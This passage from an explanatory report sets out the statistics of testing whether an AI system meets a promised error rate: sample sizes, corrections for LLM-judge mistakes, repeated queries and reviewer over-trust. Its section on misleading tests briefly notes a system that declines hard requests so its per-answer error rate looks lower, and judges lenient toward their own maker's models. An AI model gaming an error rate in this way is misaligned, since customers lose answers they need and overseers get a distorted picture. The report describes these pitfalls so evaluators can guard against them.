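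The low hallucination counts for OpenAI's models are encouraging, but they include only the errors that the automated check found and upheld, so the true counts are higher if it missed any. The check tests faithfulness by comparing the work with the supplied files. It may be worse at catching false statements about law that the files don't cover, which were the errors that troubled the Stanford researchers. At 0.03 per document, a firm that produces 1,000 such documents a year would still produce about 30 misleading statements.

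Small differences in the scores mean little, because one task out of 120 is worth 0.8 points. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.0% at maximum effort and 13.3% at high effort is two tasks.

Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. Fable 5.2 now scores 7.2%, which doesn't show that Anthropic's newer model is worse, because the July version used older tasks and a single judge and didn't penalize hallucinations separately. It also required the exact filename requested, so an agent could fail for a reason unrelated to law. Vals AI publishes a third set of results, using Harvey's own tools and grading method with some changes, and warns that they can't be compared with Artificial Analysis' scores. A vendor that quotes a LAB score should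 therefore state alongside it who ran the test, which version they used, and the number of material hallucinations.

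## Testing whether a stated error rate is met

A company that promises "at most 5% of claims are unsupported" in its contract summaries has to test its own system on its own documents, because a published benchmark score can't show whether that rate is met. The arithmetic is simple, but the test needs larger samples than most people expect, and an automated checker can make more mistakes than the system it checks.

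### The steps of a test

1. Fix the tasks, model version, instructions and search settings, along with the other points that a testable commitment must specify.
2. Draw real requests at random from the system's logs.
3. Define an error in writing, with examples, and list the errors that count as serious.
4. Choose the unit to count, such as each claim or each summary.
5. Have two people label a random sample independently, and a third settle their disagreements.
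6. Run the checker on that sample and on the remaining claims.
7. Use the labels to correct the checker's result, and report the rate with an interval.

The company should settle the definitions and the sample size before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it could stop testing as soon as the rate looked good. When Hobbs and Hinson tested their checker, they recorded in advance when they would stop, and their software would not start if anyone had changed the plan.

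A random draw gives every request the same chance of selection, so the sample can't consist of requests that customers complained about or examples a salesperson picked. The company can include more of some kinds of request, such as long contracts, but it must then weight the results by how common each kind is among all requests.

The two people shouldn't see each other's labels or the checker's verdicts. The overlap between the errors they find then gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 36, and 30 of these are on both lists. The second person found 75% of the first person's errors, so the 36 are probably about 75% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 48. Together they found 46, so about two remain. The number remaining is probably higher than this estimate, because an error that is hard for one person to see is often hard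 for the other too.

### How many claims to check

A test on a sample needs a confidence interval, usually a 95% one, which means that 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e*, the number of independent claims required is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

For a 5% rate and a margin of one percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 claims.

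Suppose the company promised that at most 5% of claims would be unsupported, and it checks 1,825 claims. If 4% are unsupported, the interval runs from 3.1% to 4.9%, which supports the promise. If 7% are unsupported, it runs from 5.8% to 8.2%, and the company has broken the promise. If 4.5% are unsupported, the interval runs from 3.5% to 5.5%, so the result is inconclusive. The contract should therefore state which party an inconclusive result favors. A customer would want the promise to count as kept only if the whole interval is below 5%, while the company would prefer to be in breach only if the whole interval is above 5%.

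Claims from the same summary aren't independent, because errors often come in clusters. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of claims checked in each summary, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, every claim adds new information. If ρ is 1, the claims in a summary are all right or all wrong, so checking ten provides no more information than checking one. With ten claims per summary and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the company needs to check about 5,110 claims instead of 1,825.

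Checking fewer claims in each summary reduces the number of labels needed but requires more documents. The last column below assumes that a reviewer needs ten minutes to become familiar with each contract and one minute to judge each claim.

| Claims checked per summary | Claims needed | Summaries needed | Hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | 1,825 | 335 |
| 3 | 2,555 | 852 | 185 |
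| 10 | 5,110 | 511 | 170 |

The 0.2 is an assumption, so the company should estimate the correlation from a small pilot. It can also allow for clusters without a formula when it calculates the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had many comparisons from each of 82 scientific papers. It drew 82 of those papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. It did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A company could do the same by drawing whole summaries at random.

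### Promises of very low error rates

If a system's true error rate were *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent outputs would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

By the rule of three, a company must check about 3/*q* outputs and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q*. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this rule to work out when someone could reasonably stop checking AI drafts. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if nobody catches it. Checking is then worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts have an error. Showing that the rate is this low requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors.

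To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, like the one Pieces advertised, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors. At five minutes per output, that is 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. If they find a single error, they would need to check about 474,000 outputs in total.

A system that meets the promised limit can also fail this test by chance. If its true error rate were 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it would still have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300,000 outputs. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 6 million.

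The reviewers would have to be almost perfect too. If they missed half of the errors, 300,000 apparently clean outputs would support only a claim of fewer than 2 errors in 100,000. An automated checker that wrongly flagged 11% of good outputs would leave people about 33,000 to read, and they would still have no assurance about the outputs it didn't flag. Most companies would do better to promise a rate they can realistically test. For example, testing a promise of fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 summaries takes about 3,000 summaries, all without a serious error.

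### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The fast commercial models in Hobbs and Hinson's test caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. The table shows how a checker with these rates would classify 10,000 claims, 5% of which are unsupported.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 335 | 1,045 | 1,380 |
| Not flagged | 165 | 8,455 | 8,620 |
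| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The checker flags 13.8% of the claims, but the company can recover the true rate of 5% if it knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake. If *F* is the share of claims flagged, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-flag rate, then

$$\text{True error rate} = \frac{F - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.138 - 0.11}{0.67 - 0.11} = \frac{0.028}{0.56} = 0.05$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the form used here. The correction works because the flagged claims consist of real errors and good claims that the checker wrongly flagged. Subtracting the false-flag rate removes most of the wrong flags, and the division then makes up for the errors the checker missed.

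The company has to estimate the catch rate and the false-flag rate from claims that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate π is

$$\frac{\dfrac{F(1-F)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_s} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_u}}{(c-f)^2}$$

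Here *n* is the number of claims that only the checker judged, and *m*ₛ and *m*ᵤ are the numbers of claims that people labeled as supported and unsupported. Suppose the checker judges 50,000 claims and people label 2,000, of which 1,900 are supported and 100 are not. If the claims are independent, the corrected rate is 5%, with an interval from 2.4% to 7.6%.

That is worse than using no checker, because the 2,000 labels alone would give 5% with a margin of about one point. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, which is more than twice the error rate the company wants to measure. Lee and colleagues' method narrows the interval mainly when the checker is accurate or labels are scarce. For a random sample as large as this one, the human result is the better headline figure.

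The checker can still save work if the company uses it to decide which claims people label. In the example, 24% of the flagged claims are wrong, but only 1.9% of the others are. People could label random samples of about 400 flagged and 800 unflagged claims. The company would then multiply the share of errors in each group by the group's share of all claims, and add the results:

$$0.138 \times 24.3\% + 0.862 \times 1.9\% \approx 5\%$$

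This gives a margin of error of one percentage point with about 1,200 labels instead of 1,825, and the company doesn't need to know the checker's accuracy beforehand.

### When the correction fails

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-flag rate when errors are uncommon. With 13.8% of claims flagged, the company would calculate an error rate of 8.3% if it assumed a false-flag rate of 9% instead of 11%, and 1.5% if it assumed 13%. If only 10% of a sample's claims happened to be flagged, the formula would give a negative error rate even with the correct false-flag rate of 11%.

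A weak checker makes this worse because the formula divides by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, a difference known as Youden's *J*. The checker in the example has a *J* of 0.56. If *J* were 0.1, a chance difference of one percentage point in the share of flagged claims would move the estimate by ten percentage points. If *J* were zero, the checker would flag correct and incorrect claims equally often, so no formula could recover the error rate from the share flagged.

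The correction also fails if the company measures the checker's accuracy on one system and uses it for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested Mistral Large as a judge of two small models' answers to biology questions. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B, which may be no better than chance. In one comparison, reusing the accuracy figures made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. The company therefore needs labels on its own outputs, even if a vendor supplies accuracy figures for its checker.

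A checker that flags nothing is not reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a checker for AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The checker detected only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and on one set of data it flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to work from. A company in this position should have people read a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

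### Asking the same question more than once

A test that asks each question once can't distinguish a system that always fails on the same few questions from one that occasionally fails on any of them. Suppose two systems are each right 97% of the time. One always fails on the same 3 of 100 questions and always answers the other 97 correctly. The other has a 3% chance of failing on any attempt, so if each question is asked four times, it answers only about 89 of the 100 correctly every time. Staff could learn to handle the three questions the first system gets wrong, but they couldn't predict the second system's errors.

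*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability in 18 models. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November, has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four closely related ones. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When every attempt in a family had to succeed, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100%, so they were able to do the tasks but didn't do them every time. Across all 18 models, the family score was 7.6 to 80.1 points lower when every attempt had to succeed than when one success was enough.

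Kelly and colleagues built the families from prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary simple requests. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which makes the results more relevant to reading charts and scans than to summarizing a contract's text. The gap between single and repeated attempts is still a good reason to repeat a company's own tests.

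Answers can also change from day to day. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported the first results from its benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

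The chatbots were accurate on many questions, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones, but some presented old information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. Full Fact also found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. This is evidence that answers change, but not of how often they do. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer one day in ten, a test on a single day would have a 90% chance of missing it.

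A company could repeat a few hundred of its sampled requests four times each, on different days and with different wording. It should report both the average error rate and the share of requests that the system got right every time. It shouldn't count the repeats as independent evidence. If the correlation between attempts at the same request is 0.5, for example, running 500 requests four times each gives about as precise an estimate of the average error rate as running 800 requests once.

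### Ways a test can mislead

Testing on easy samples is probably the simplest way to get a good result. Suppose 90% of a company's requests are short questions with a 2% error rate, and 10% are summaries of long contracts with a 12% error rate. The overall rate is 3%, but a test that leaves out the long contracts would measure 2%. A test made only of difficult requests would overstate the error rate.

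Declining questions can hide the same weakness. If the system in that example learned to decline every long contract, its error rate per answer would fall from 3% to 2% without any of its answers improving. A rise in the share of declined requests therefore needs an explanation, even if the error rate has fallen.

A checker from the same maker as the model may be too lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, found fewer hallucinations in its own responses than two other companies' models did. Checkers can also do badly for other reasons. In Fiedler's biology test, a Google model and Mistral's model were both much worse at judging answers from Google's Gemma than answers from Alibaba's Qwen, so the cause was probably something about the answers. Using a different maker's checker is a sensible precaution, but the company still has to compare the checker's verdicts with human labels.

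Results for an old model version are weak evidence about the current one, and detecting small changes takes many claims. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has raised the error rate from 5% to 6%, a company would need about 8,200 independent claims from each version. Running both versions on the same requests can reduce this number, because some of the differences between requests then cancel out. Providers can withdraw a hosted model, so the company should save the old version's outputs while that version is still available.

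### Whether reviewers keep checking

People may stop checking carefully once a system has usually been right. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The most relevant evidence on written drafts is a 2025 simulation study by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. epocrates adds that doctors sent 35% to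 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

If doctors behaved this way in practice and 5% of drafts were faulty, 3.3% of the messages sent would still contain errors. But this was a small simulation with only four faulty drafts. Doctors might take more care with real patients, or less, since errors would be rarer and the doctors busier.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate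 fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead an expert, but it doesn't show that the expert had stopped examining the mammogram.

There is weaker evidence that checking declines over time. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers' average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. They may have been checking less, or the agents' code may have improved. Their comments didn't become less specific or less useful by the four measures tested, but those measures can't detect a reviewer who approves code without comment.

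Lijo tested over-trust directly by having an AI reviewer, rather than people, check short briefs against company filings. When the reviewer's instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. If people respond similarly, a company that advertises a very low error rate could weaken the review meant to catch the remaining errors.

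*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, presumably as a share of notes. One reason may be that people can recognize a wrongly transcribed word from its context, a clue they don't have with a plausible false statement. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

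A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors, including omissions, in the drafts they check. Suppose they catch 80 of 100 planted errors and report that 4% of the real claims are wrong. If they rarely reject good claims, and the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, the true error rate is about 4% / 0.8 = 5%. The company should keep planting errors after the test ends, since reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Before a draft reaches a customer, the company must also remove any planted errors the reviewers missed.
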